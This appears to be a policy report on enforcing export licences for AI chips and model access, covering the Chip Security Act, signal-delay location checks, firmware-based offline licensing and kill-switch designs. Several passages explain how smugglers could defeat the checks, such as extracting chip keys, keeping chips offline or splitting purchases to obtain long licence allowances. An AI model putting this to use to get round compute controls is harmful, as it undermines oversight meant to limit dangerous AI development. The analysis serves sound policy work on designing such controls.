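# Enforcing licences on AI compute and model access: notification, graduated restriction and shutdown

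## What is being licensed, and what can a failed check mean?

Governments control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) partly through licences, which are official permissions to export, possess, use or give access to the chips that AI runs on and, more recently, some of the models themselves. The United States began restricting exports of its most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. A licence sets conditions on who may use the chips, where, and for what purpose, and somebody has to check that the holder meets them. When the holder does not pass a check, the authority can record the result and leave the system running, limit its use, or shut it down. A shutdown may take a tool away from a hospital that did nothing wrong, but leaving the system running may give a smuggler several more months of computing.

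Regulators chose chips because they are easier to control than anything else that goes into an AI system. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 possible control mechanisms by a University of Chester researcher, gives the usual reasons. Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI systems, is detectable because a large training run needs a building full of machines and a great deal of electricity. Governments can also restrict access to compute by blocking sales, and anyone with access to the machines can measure it. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes the dangers governments have in mind: mass surveillance, cyberattacks and the design of new biological weapons.

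A control on chip sales is weak once the chip has been sold. Ansari points out that export controls depend on somebody being able to verify who is using a chip after the sale, notice when it moves on through a third country, and stop a restricted company from renting equivalent computing power elsewhere. The controls provide none of these abilities.

Models are a newer target for licensing. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers and customers reach it over a network, so the provider can cut or limit access at any time. Most leading US models work this way, but National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that anyone can download most of the leading Chinese models and run them anywhere, after which no provider can shut them off.

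### Two things called a licence

A legal licence is a government's permission to export, possess, use or give access to controlled chips or models. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants licences for chips and enforces them with investigations and fines. These measures do not change how the hardware works, so a smuggled chip computes as fast as a lawful one.

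A digital licence is a cryptographically signed file that a chip must hold to keep working or to do certain kinds of work. The signature is a code that the chip can verify and only the issuer can produce, which prevents forgery. CNAS calls this an "operating license". In its description, a security module ties the chip's functioning to a key that the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews, much as with subscription software. A licence's renewal interval is how long it lasts before a new one is needed.

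Only legal licences govern AI chips today. In 2024, CNAS thought firmware updates could add an early form of digital licensing to exported chips in the short term. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as needing research and development, and cited an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to build and another four years before enough chips had it. Similar commercial schemes exist, such as Intel On Demand, which unlocks features on processors the customer already owns. But nobody has shown that such a scheme would withstand an owner who has a laboratory and a motive to break it.

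Either licence can also be valid when the other is not. A company with a valid export licence may have an expired licence file because a server was down, while a smuggler may have a chip whose file is valid for another three weeks. A failed digital check is therefore a reason to examine the holder's legal position, but it does not establish that the holder is unlicensed.

### The licences in force in December 2026

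The current policy on chip exports to China dates from 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning that it refused them by default. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips roughly at or below the level of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for end users in China or Macau. The conditions are fairly heavy: shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has sold of that product in the United States, an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen whoever uses them remotely. The presumption of denial still applies to faster chips and to sales to Chinese-headquartered companies located elsewhere.

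That last point caused enough confusion that BIS (2026) issued guidance on 31 May reminding exporters that the requirement applies wherever the company's data centre is. BIS added that, "until further notice", the guidance did not oblige "bona fide operators" of data centres to stop using chips they already had. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS neither defined those operators nor gave a timeline.

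The newest instrument covers rented computing. Until November, a Chinese company that could not buy chips could often rent time on them in a third country, and BIS had advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules. BIS closed that gap with an interim final rule, published on 19 November 2026 with immediate effect. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the destination is a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country on a US arms-embargo list. TPP is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule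 Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule adds together the chips at linked sites, so splitting them up does not avoid the threshold.

Under the rule, chips already installed can later come to need a licence if the use of their capacity changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, so a data centre could presumably fall out of compliance because a Chinese company bought one of its customers. Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The text may still change, since BIS is taking comments until 19 January. The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced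 AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a bill on remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new authority.

There are far fewer written rules for models. The November rule removed an export control on model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 but no one ever enforced. A voluntary arrangement remains under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of cyber abilities. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

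Officials finished the framework in August but have not published it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the thresholds and the list of trusted partners were unknown to the public and much of the industry. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework covers closed models that companies choose to submit and does not restrict open models after release.

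Conner (2026) argues that this framework is licensing in practice, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare. He had made the case at length in August in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department put an export licence requirement on two models from the developer Anthropic. Two weeks after that, OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration approved it. A company that has seen this happen to a competitor is unlikely to treat the next request as optional. Conner's reading of the incentives seems right, though the order's disclaimer still matters in law, and the framework does not cover developers who publish open models.

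Secrecy matters more than the label for enforcement, because a failed check means that a condition was not met, and outsiders cannot tell what the conditions are.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, attaches duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, without requiring prior permission. Performing that many operations would take 750 H100s about 13 months at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

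### Who stands between the regulator and the patient

A chip licence affects the public through a chain of businesses. BIS issues the licence to a chip maker or exporter, who supplies a data centre. The data centre rents capacity to a model provider, and a business customer builds the provider's model into its own service. The people who rely on that service have probably never heard of BIS.

The November rule extends duties far down this chain. Suppliers must obtain information about the checks that a data centre makes on its customers, and must warn buyers that a later change of use may need a licence. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the rule also covers data-centre customers who train or provide models for companies in restricted countries.

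Each party in the chain can restrict access in its own way. BIS can refuse a licence, a chip maker could one day withhold a digital renewal, a data centre can suspend an account, and a model provider can block a user. Acting near the top of the chain is simpler for the regulator but affects more people who have broken no rule, because a data centre that loses its chips can no longer serve any of the customers using them. The hospital at the end of the chain may not know which data centre it depends on. The government is encouraging that dependence through the June order, which directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain AI-enabled cybersecurity tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

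### Four kinds of failed check

A failed check is any test of licence conditions that does not return a pass. This can happen in very different situations, and most problems in designing a response come from treating them alike.

In a confirmed breach, the authority has established that the holder broke a condition. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) gives an example from chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, a US manufacturer, used its Korean subsidiary to ship machines worth about $126 million to a blacklisted company without a licence. It agreed to pay about $252 million, the legal maximum, and to audit its compliance programme. The evidence was solid, but the settlement came in February 2026, years after the shipments in 2021 and 2022. A regulator that waits for this standard of proof before acting on AI chips will often act after the hardware is out of date.

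Signs of tampering are weaker evidence of something potentially worse. CNAS proposes making chips "tamper-evident", so that an attempt to interfere with them leaves a permanent mark. But an inspector who finds a broken seal over a server's security module can't tell from the seal whether somebody was trying to defeat the licence or a technician was careless while replacing a fan.

A failed check can also mean that evidence is missing, because the check produced no answer. In a location query, for example, a trusted server sends the chip a cryptographic challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance: a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. But a slow reply, or none, is equally consistent with a smuggled chip, a congested network or a misconfigured firewall.

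US law already addresses missing evidence at the point of sale. If a data centre cannot or will not give enough information about its customers, the exporter has a red flag to resolve before shipping, and Holland & Knight reads the rule as creating a presumption that the exporter knew of a prohibited use. That is strict, but it usually only delays delivery. Applying the same presumption to chips already in use would be a much bigger step.

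Last, an administrative lapse occurs when the holder qualifies for a renewal but does not have it, because an employee missed the date or the licence server was unreachable. The issuer may be entirely at fault. Ansari lists a version of this among the unsolved problems of schemes in which several governments must jointly approve a large training run, because nobody has worked out what happens when one government does not answer.

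These categories can be hard to tell apart at first. On the first day, a regulator may know only that a chip has stopped responding, which could mean that the chip was stolen or that its server has failed. A failed check on a licence holder who has broken no condition is a false alarm, and the right response depends heavily on how common false alarms are.

### Three responses, and what happens by default

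The available responses, in rising order of severity, are as follows.

- Notification reports the failed check to an authority and leaves the system running unchanged.
- Graduated restriction limits speed, scale, users or capabilities, in steps that the authority can tighten or relax.
- Hard shutdown stops the chip or model altogether until somebody authorises it again.

These categories overlap a little in practice. Ansari describes a proposal under which a chip with an expired licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal performance. This is formally a restriction, but a job that used to take a day would take over three months, so for most users it amounts to a shutdown.

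Designers must separately choose what the system does when a check cannot be completed and no human has yet made a decision. A system fails closed if it stops, and fails open if it carries on. A chip that halts when its file expires fails closed, whatever the reason for the expiry. Failing open protects users from the issuer's mistakes, but it also lets a cheat evade the check simply by unplugging the network cable. Letting the chip carry on for a fixed period before it stops can partly protect users and partly prevent this evasion, but someone still has to choose the length of that period.

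### One missed renewal, two users

If digital licences were in use and the licence server went down overnight, two holders could miss the same renewal without having done anything wrong. One might be a hospital with 16 H100-class chips that help its radiologists read emergency scans. The other might be a company with 10,000 of the same chips, halfway through training a new model.

If both sets of chips fail closed, the company loses time and money. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so the company can restart from the last copy when the server returns. The hospital is affected as soon as the next ambulance arrives. Its staff need a fallback (an older model, a second supplier or a manual procedure), and if they have not practised using it, patients face delays. Emergency radiology is an essential service, meaning one whose interruption endangers life, safety or the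 basic working of the economy.

Suppose that both fail open for a week, and that this time each holder really is cheating. The hospital's chips come to about 2 per cent of the November rule's threshold and would run for about 2,700 chip-hours that week. The cluster is 13 times over the threshold and would run for 1.68 million chip-hours. At 40 per cent of peak speed, that is enough for about a quarter of the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin. Letting the chips run does little harm at the hospital and stopping them does a lot, while the opposite is true at the cluster, so a single rule will be wrong for one of them.

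Notification seems sensible for the hospital, and a short grace period followed by restriction or shutdown for the cluster. But their chips are identical, so something other than the chip has to distinguish the two. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training from power draw and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work, as a company might do to get the gentler treatment. Many hospitals will also not own the chips they rely on. They will use a model hosted in somebody else's data centre, possibly on the same machines as a training run, in which case shutting down the training run would also shut down the hospital's model.

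## When is notification enough?

Notification, the lightest of the three responses, lets the chip keep running while officials decide what to do. The main example is the Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require companies to verify where advanced AI chips are after export. By early December 2026, Congress was close to passing it as part of the annual defence bill. The incident reports in the AI Kill Switch Act are another example of notification.

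### What the Chip Security Act requires

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a heavily revised version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. That version would give the Commerce Department one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips that can reliably verify whether somebody has diverted them to a forbidden destination.

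The mechanism can be a location signal from the chip, but periodic audits at the customer's site also count, as do attestations from a US-headquartered company that the chips are all accounted for. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one of these is enough, and Commerce decides which. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, makes the good point that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a dishonest data centre could hide violations before the auditors arrive.

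The committee's revision changed the duty to report most. The House of Representatives' original *Chip Security Act* (2025) required a licence holder to tell BIS if it obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The committee version requires a report whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that the chip has not been diverted. Missing evidence is one kind of failed check, so it is enough to trigger a report. People first get a "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism, and Commerce must decide how long that is.

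In June, Huizenga proposed adding a further revision, the House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), to the House defence bill. The revision made the reporting duty optional.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Committee version, March 2026 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for requiring a mechanism | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reporting duty | Commerce must impose it | Commerce must impose it | Commerce may impose it |
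| What triggers a report | Credible information of diversion or tampering | No confirmation that the chip is undiverted | No confirmation that the chip is undiverted |
| Deadline for studying stronger mechanisms | One year | Two years | Two years |
| If Commerce finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

If the committee's deadlines survive and the bill becomes law this month, the first mechanisms could arrive as late as December 2027. The stronger ones could take until the end of 2030, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to require them. Commerce could move faster.

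The House passed its defence bill without comparable export controls, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. The Senate's version included the act and two other chip bills. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had discussed the measures with lawmakers but had not endorsed them. In early December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, agreed to include all three in the final package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. Eastland's sources described the latest changes as minimal, but negotiators had not yet released the text, so the public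 could not tell whether the reporting duty was compulsory or optional.

### How a chip can show where it is

Location checking by signal delay, also called ping-based location verification, is the timed query introduced earlier. Its full steps are as follows.

1. The chip holds a secret cryptographic key, and the verifier keeps a matching public key on file.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
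3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back.
4. The server checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the time the exchange took.
5. The server multiplies that time by the speed of light and halves the result, because the signal went both ways. The chip cannot be further away than this.
6. Other landmark servers do the same, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the resulting circles.

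Suppose a company is licensed to use a chip in Singapore. A server there gets a valid reply in 2 milliseconds, so the chip is within 300 kilometres. Hainan, China's southernmost province, is about 1,900 kilometres away, and a reply from there would take at least 12 milliseconds. The chip is therefore not in mainland China, provided the key is still inside it.

A slow reply is much less informative, because both cheats and ordinary networks can add delay. If the Singapore server waits 40 milliseconds for a reply, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 kilometres, which includes both Singapore and Shanghai. The method is therefore good for clearing honest owners but not for proving that a chip was smuggled. A quick reply to a landmark server near the Chinese border could in principle reveal a smuggled chip, but a smuggler has no reason to let the chip answer.

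Timing a chip's replies to a server locates the chip more precisely when the server is nearby. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, puts the precision at about 50 miles. That would require a reply within roughly half a millisecond, so the landmark server would have to be close to the data centre. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says the method is much less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake and precise enough for export controls. That seems right for identifying which country a chip is in, but less so for a data centre just outside the Chinese border.

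Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract the key needed to fake its replies. A computer in Singapore could then pass every location check for a chip in Shenzhen. They propose identifying chips by small physical differences in the hardware instead, and their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. Nobody has shown that this works across hundreds of thousands of chips.

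Even an accurate location check doesn't show who is using a chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The location is the same in both cases, but the November rule on rented computing treats them differently, so a data centre could breach it for months while every chip passes its location check.

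A missing response is the hardest result to interpret, because neither a spare chip in its box nor a smuggled chip responds. Chips in "air-gapped" data centres, which have no outside network connection, would never respond either, so the act accepts audits and attestations for them instead. For everyone else, the duration of the silence and the number of chips affected are probably the useful clues. One chip that stops responding for a weekend is most likely broken, whereas 2,000 chips from the same reseller that have never responded since delivery need an explanation.

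### What CSET found

The most thorough comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Feldgoise summarised it in an interview with Tavenner (2026), *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The report assesses whether physical inspections, inspections by mail or video, inventory software and geolocation give results that are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four standards. The others fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy.

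CSET compared the two methods that passed by simulating the cost of each and the number of diverted chips it would detect in more than 10 million scenarios. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. This is strong evidence for funding signal-delay checks first, but it doesn't settle whether the money would be better spent on investigators. CSET also sees serious limitations in signal-delay checks and wants inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results. It recommends that BIS let companies use any method that meets the four standards. The act's option of company attestations looks weak by those standards, since it relies on trusting a company's account of its own chips.

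CSET expects location checks to generate leads by flagging chips outside their intended locations, and to make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers would have to spend money defeating the checks. Feldgoise said that some smugglers might give up as a result, but that nobody can know how many.

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers move now, either. Tavenner cites an estimate of more than 450,000 advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. An earlier estimate for 2024 alone was 140,000 chips, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund values at $5–7 billion. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, reports that those chips would have made up about 10 per cent of China's AI training capacity, or 40 per cent on high-end estimates. The research group Epoch AI has estimated that smuggled chips provide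 about a third of China's AI computing power, and possibly most of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*.

These figures come from statistical models built on the ten or more schemes that prosecutors and journalists have exposed. Their weak point is that they have to assume how much smuggling remains hidden. If half is hidden, the true total is twice what investigators have found, and if 90 per cent is hidden, it is ten times as large. Location checks would help narrow that range even if they never stopped a shipment. This argument for them is underrated, since the government is currently choosing penalties and staffing levels without knowing the size of the problem.

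The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a column by a former congressman who opposes the bill. But Nvidia had already built an optional version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers, as TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported. The company has now announced that it will require "neoclouds" (firms that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to install its tracking software. According to Eastland, the software can locate processors for US government audits. Making the software a condition of sale weakens the claim that the technology is infeasible, though its reliability across the world market remains unproven.

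### Does the act mandate a kill switch?

Critics of the Chip Security Act warn that it could lead to chips that the US government or a hacker could turn off. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* cites a clause in the Senate bill that orders a study of "methods to modify the functionality" of chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches and that a location check could not alter a chip's performance.

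The House of Representatives bill of May 2025 also contained the clause. The clause required the Commerce Department to study ways of modifying illicitly acquired chips and, if the department judged a method appropriate, to require it on exported chips within two years. The original bill therefore could have led to a kill switch, though it did not mandate one.

The June amendment removes that clause and adds a rule that nothing in the section may be read to direct Commerce to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area. The rule also covers location mechanisms that need physical changes to the hardware. So the critics are wrong about the revised text, which contains no mandate.

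"Forbids" is too strong, because telling Commerce that the act does not direct it to do something is different from telling Commerce not to do it. The amendment also does not change the department's other export-control powers, and it keeps a study of "any other method" for preventing unauthorised use. A future administration that wanted a kill switch could argue that it already had the authority. It would face a lawsuit, but there would be no clear prohibition.

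The supporters are right that software can sign a number and return it without having any command that slows or stops the chip. The critics' worry about hackers still applies after the redrafting, because any additional software that communicates with an outside server can have flaws. That is a reason to test the software carefully, and it applies equally to the monitoring tools that data centres already run.

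In May 2025, Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, announced plans for a bill directing Commerce to write rules that would track exported chips and prevent them from booting without a proper licence. This hard shutdown at start-up would make smuggled chips unusable without anyone having to investigate first. But it would also disable a hospital server that restarted after a power cut if its licence file had expired by mistake. Foster later co-sponsored the less restrictive Chip Security Act, which would require both cases to be reported but would not shut down the chips.

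### What happens after the report

The case for notification is that mistakes do little harm. When an honest data centre fails a check, its staff answer some questions and perhaps receive an inspector, and its customers never notice. The authority can therefore ask for reports on the basis of weak evidence, such as a few days of silence, that would never justify cutting off a service. It can also learn how often checks fail for innocent reasons, which it would need to know before responding more harshly to failed checks.

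Notification still has drawbacks. According to the Townhall column, foreign manufacturers advertised satellites free of American parts after Congress tightened export rules on satellites in 1998. The column warns that buyers could turn to Chinese chips in the same way, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but the column criticises three bills together, and a location report is surely the least burdensome of their requirements. Supporters expect chip tracking to increase exports, because a government that can track chips has less reason to refuse sales to countries with a smuggling problem. The June amendment would let Commerce waive the requirements if they harmed American competitiveness too much.

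The larger difficulty is that a report prevents nothing until somebody acts on it. That job falls to BIS, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the agency's resources as "extremely constrained". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee version of the bill would add work for 10 full-time employees, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. Those employees would finalise regulations, process licence applications, identify unlicensed exporters and write reports to Congress. The estimate does not separately budget for following up on thousands of chips that fail to report.

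Suppose the act covers a million chips, and each month one in a thousand stops reporting for an innocent reason and does not resume within the repair period. BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a month. If all 10 new employees did nothing else, each would have about five to resolve every working day, many of them in data centres on the other side of the world. Software could group the reports and pick out the worst patterns, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* rightly points out that such signals help a small agency decide where to look. But a false alarm that causes the data centre little trouble still takes up an investigator's time, which helps smugglers.

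The regulator's speed matters as much as its staffing. The 10,000-chip cluster described earlier would reach the EU's threshold in about four weeks, whereas BIS took about four years to settle with Applied Materials. That case was complicated and concerned manufacturing equipment. A location report could considerably shorten the early stages of a chip investigation, but even a three-month response would come too late to prevent a large training run.

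Later penalties can compensate for slow enforcement if the prospect of them deters people from breaking the rules. Applied Materials paid a penalty of twice the value of what it had shipped. A smuggler who cares only about money and expects a profit of 40 per cent of a shipment's value would be deterred by a fine that large if he thought the chance of paying it was above 20 per cent. He would stay out if half of all smuggling were detected and fined, but carry on if only a tenth were. Uncertainty about how much smuggling goes undetected therefore makes it uncertain whether the penalties work.

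The risk of prison changes the calculation, and prosecutors have become more active. In March 2026 they indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). On 1 October they arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China on paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore (El Español, *A la caza del chip de IA*, 2026). At the prices implied by the 2024 estimate, 450,000 chips would be worth $16–22 billion, so that case amounts to less than 2 per cent of two years' smuggling. Shell companies, the largest smuggling route that Tom's Hardware describes, also have little to lose from a fine. The Congressional Budget Office expects the act to expose "very few additional people and entities" to penalties, which suggests that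 it does not foresee many more prosecutions.

The usefulness of a report also depends on where the chip is. BIS cannot send an inspector to seize a server in Shenzhen, so notification does not prevent any misuse of chips already in China. Once a smuggled chip stops responding, a report can at most help BIS identify the reseller who handled it and stop the next shipment. That is still useful, and Feldgoise describes disrupting large smuggling rings as the realistic goal of enforcement.

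Notification works much better on a holder who has something to lose and whom the authority can reach. A cloud company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying Nvidia chips will answer questions about the ones it has, because BIS can refuse its next licence if the answers are poor. The hospital with 16 chips is an even easier case. Notification is enough for both, as long as BIS sets a date by which somebody must produce the silent chips for inspection. For the 10,000-chip cluster, the date would have to be within days, and an agency that cannot meet it needs some way to limit the cluster while it investigates.

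## How does a hard shutdown of AI chips work, and how quickly does it take effect?

A digital licence could stop a suspicious cluster without waiting for an investigator to visit, because the chips would halt when their permission ran out. The most detailed public plan for doing this on existing chips is called offline licensing. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that a chip maker could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. This version is a delayed hard shutdown, since the chip stops completely but only after it has used up its current allowance.

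"Offline" means that the chip checks the licence itself and needs no live connection to the regulator. Somebody could deliver renewals by hand to a data centre with no outside network. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a 2026 paper on access to AI models, counts this among the ways to govern chips that are rarely or never online.

### The licence file and the meter

The licence is a small file containing the identity number of the one chip it is for, a serial number, and an allowance in clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock, and a modern AI chip completes more than a billion of them each second. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key.

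1. When the chip starts up, it verifies that its maker signed the firmware and looks in its memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence carries its own identity number, a serial number higher than any it has used before, a sensible allowance and a genuine signature.
3. If the licence passes, the chip permanently records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter. The owner can now use the chip normally.
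4. The meter counts down as the clock ticks.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another stored licence, which goes through the same checks.
6. If there is none, the chip displays an error requesting more licences and does no further computing until a valid one arrives.

The identity number prevents an owner from running a thousand chips on one licence, and the rising serial numbers prevent anyone from using the same licence twice. Petrie chose clock cycles because every chip can count them and they closely follow running time. The count doesn't show what work the chip is doing, so a cycle spent reading an emergency scan uses up as much of the licence as one spent training a model.

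The file has no expiry date, so a chip stored with the power off keeps its unused licences indefinitely, and a smuggler could start using them a year later. The allowance limits how much computing the owner can do after a refusal, but it sets a deadline only if the chip is running.

To renew, the owner sends the regulator a list of chip identity numbers, which can be done by email, and gets back a batch of signed files. Petrie would let chip makers distribute the files but not decide who receives them, because they have commercial reasons to avoid refusing their own customers.

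### Why withhold a file instead of sending an order?

A stop signal would be much faster. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026), a Princeton undergraduate thesis, presents a circuit that disables or slows a chip when it receives a valid signal from a trusted monitor. Forzani tested the circuit in chip-design code for two small graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Authenticating the signal took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a millionth of a second at 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz). *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026), a later paper from the same university, gives the switch's own response time as one cycle.

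*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that refusing to renew a licence is the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner can block any message telling the chip to stop. A smuggler, for example, could keep the chip off the internet. A chip with an expiring licence stops when the licence runs out unless a renewal arrives, so disconnecting it does not prevent the shutdown. Engineers call this a deadman's switch, after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go of it.

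That seems right for hostile owners. It matters less for a cloud company that wants to stay in business, which would probably switch off a customer's chips within an hour of being ordered to. A regulator could use orders for companies like that and rely on expiry for everyone else.

Because the chip fails closed when its licence expires, honest users also lose the use of it if no new licence file arrives before their allowance runs out. Licensing also means that a slow investigation hurts the holder rather than the regulator, because the regulator can withhold the next file until it is satisfied. This is useful against a smuggler, but it may also hold up a hospital that has failed to submit a form.

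### How long does a refused chip keep running?

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. At an assumed speed of 1.7 GHz, it lasts 10^15 ÷ (1.7 × 10^9) seconds, or about 6.8 days. A chip with only that licence would stop within a week of the issuer refusing to grant another, but it would also stop if the issuer's servers were down for a week.

Petrie therefore suggests storing several licences on the chip. Four would last about 27 days, so a hospital could keep its chips running that long without hearing from the issuer. But a smuggler who loaded four licences the day before the regulator refused him more could keep his running just as long.

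For every licence that works by expiring, the longest outage an honest owner can survive is also the longest time a violator can keep running after a refusal. A chip that holds *n* licences, each lasting for a time *T*, can run for *nT* without a new one. No new licence arrives whether the issuer has refused a renewal or lost its data centre in a fire, so the chip can run for the same length of time in either case.

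The honest owner does slightly worse, because an outage can start just before a delivery. If the owner replaces each licence as it runs out, only *n* − 1 licences are left at that point. Four licences therefore guarantee about 20 days of protection but allow up to 27 days of misuse. Shorter licences narrow this gap, and 27 one-day licences would guarantee 26 days. But no combination of *n* and *T* makes the guaranteed protection longer than the possible misuse.

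The delay matters more when there are more chips. The table below compares the 10,000-chip training cluster and the hospital with 16 chips from earlier, assuming H100-class chips running at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The last two columns show how much computing each could do after a refusal, as a share of the 10^25 operations at which the EU's extra duties begin.

| Licences held when renewals stop | Maximum running time | 10,000-chip cluster | 16-chip hospital |
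|---|---|---|---|
| One lasting a day | 1 day | 3% | 0.005% |
| One of 10^15 cycles | 6.8 days | 23% | 0.04% |
| Four of 10^15 cycles | 27 days | 93% | 0.15% |
| One lasting three months | 90 days | 308% | 0.5% |

With four stored licences, the cluster could do nearly all of a 10^25-operation training run after the regulator had refused it. A shutdown that slow would be close to useless against the users it is meant to stop. A one-day licence would work much better, but only if the issuer could guarantee that it would never be unreachable for more than a day. The hospital could hold three months of licences and still do very little computing by comparison.

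The issuer writes the allowance into each file separately, so it could give the cluster one day and the hospital three months even though their chips are identical. However, a buyer could exploit this by posing as many hospitals. With 625 purchases of 16 chips each, the buyer could assemble a 10,000-chip cluster with three months of licences already loaded. Long allowances are therefore safest where somebody occasionally visits to check that the chips are still there.

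Stored licences protect chips well against brief faults. If one weekly renewal in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, and a million chips each held a single licence, about 1,000 would stop every week. With four licences, a chip would stop only after four failures in a row, which would have a one-in-a-trillion chance if the faults were independent. Real faults often persist, though. A lapsed contract or a misspelled company name will cause the same failure every week until someone corrects it. A warning at the first failure would give the owner about 20 days to fix the problem, and is probably the most useful addition the issuer could make to the scheme.

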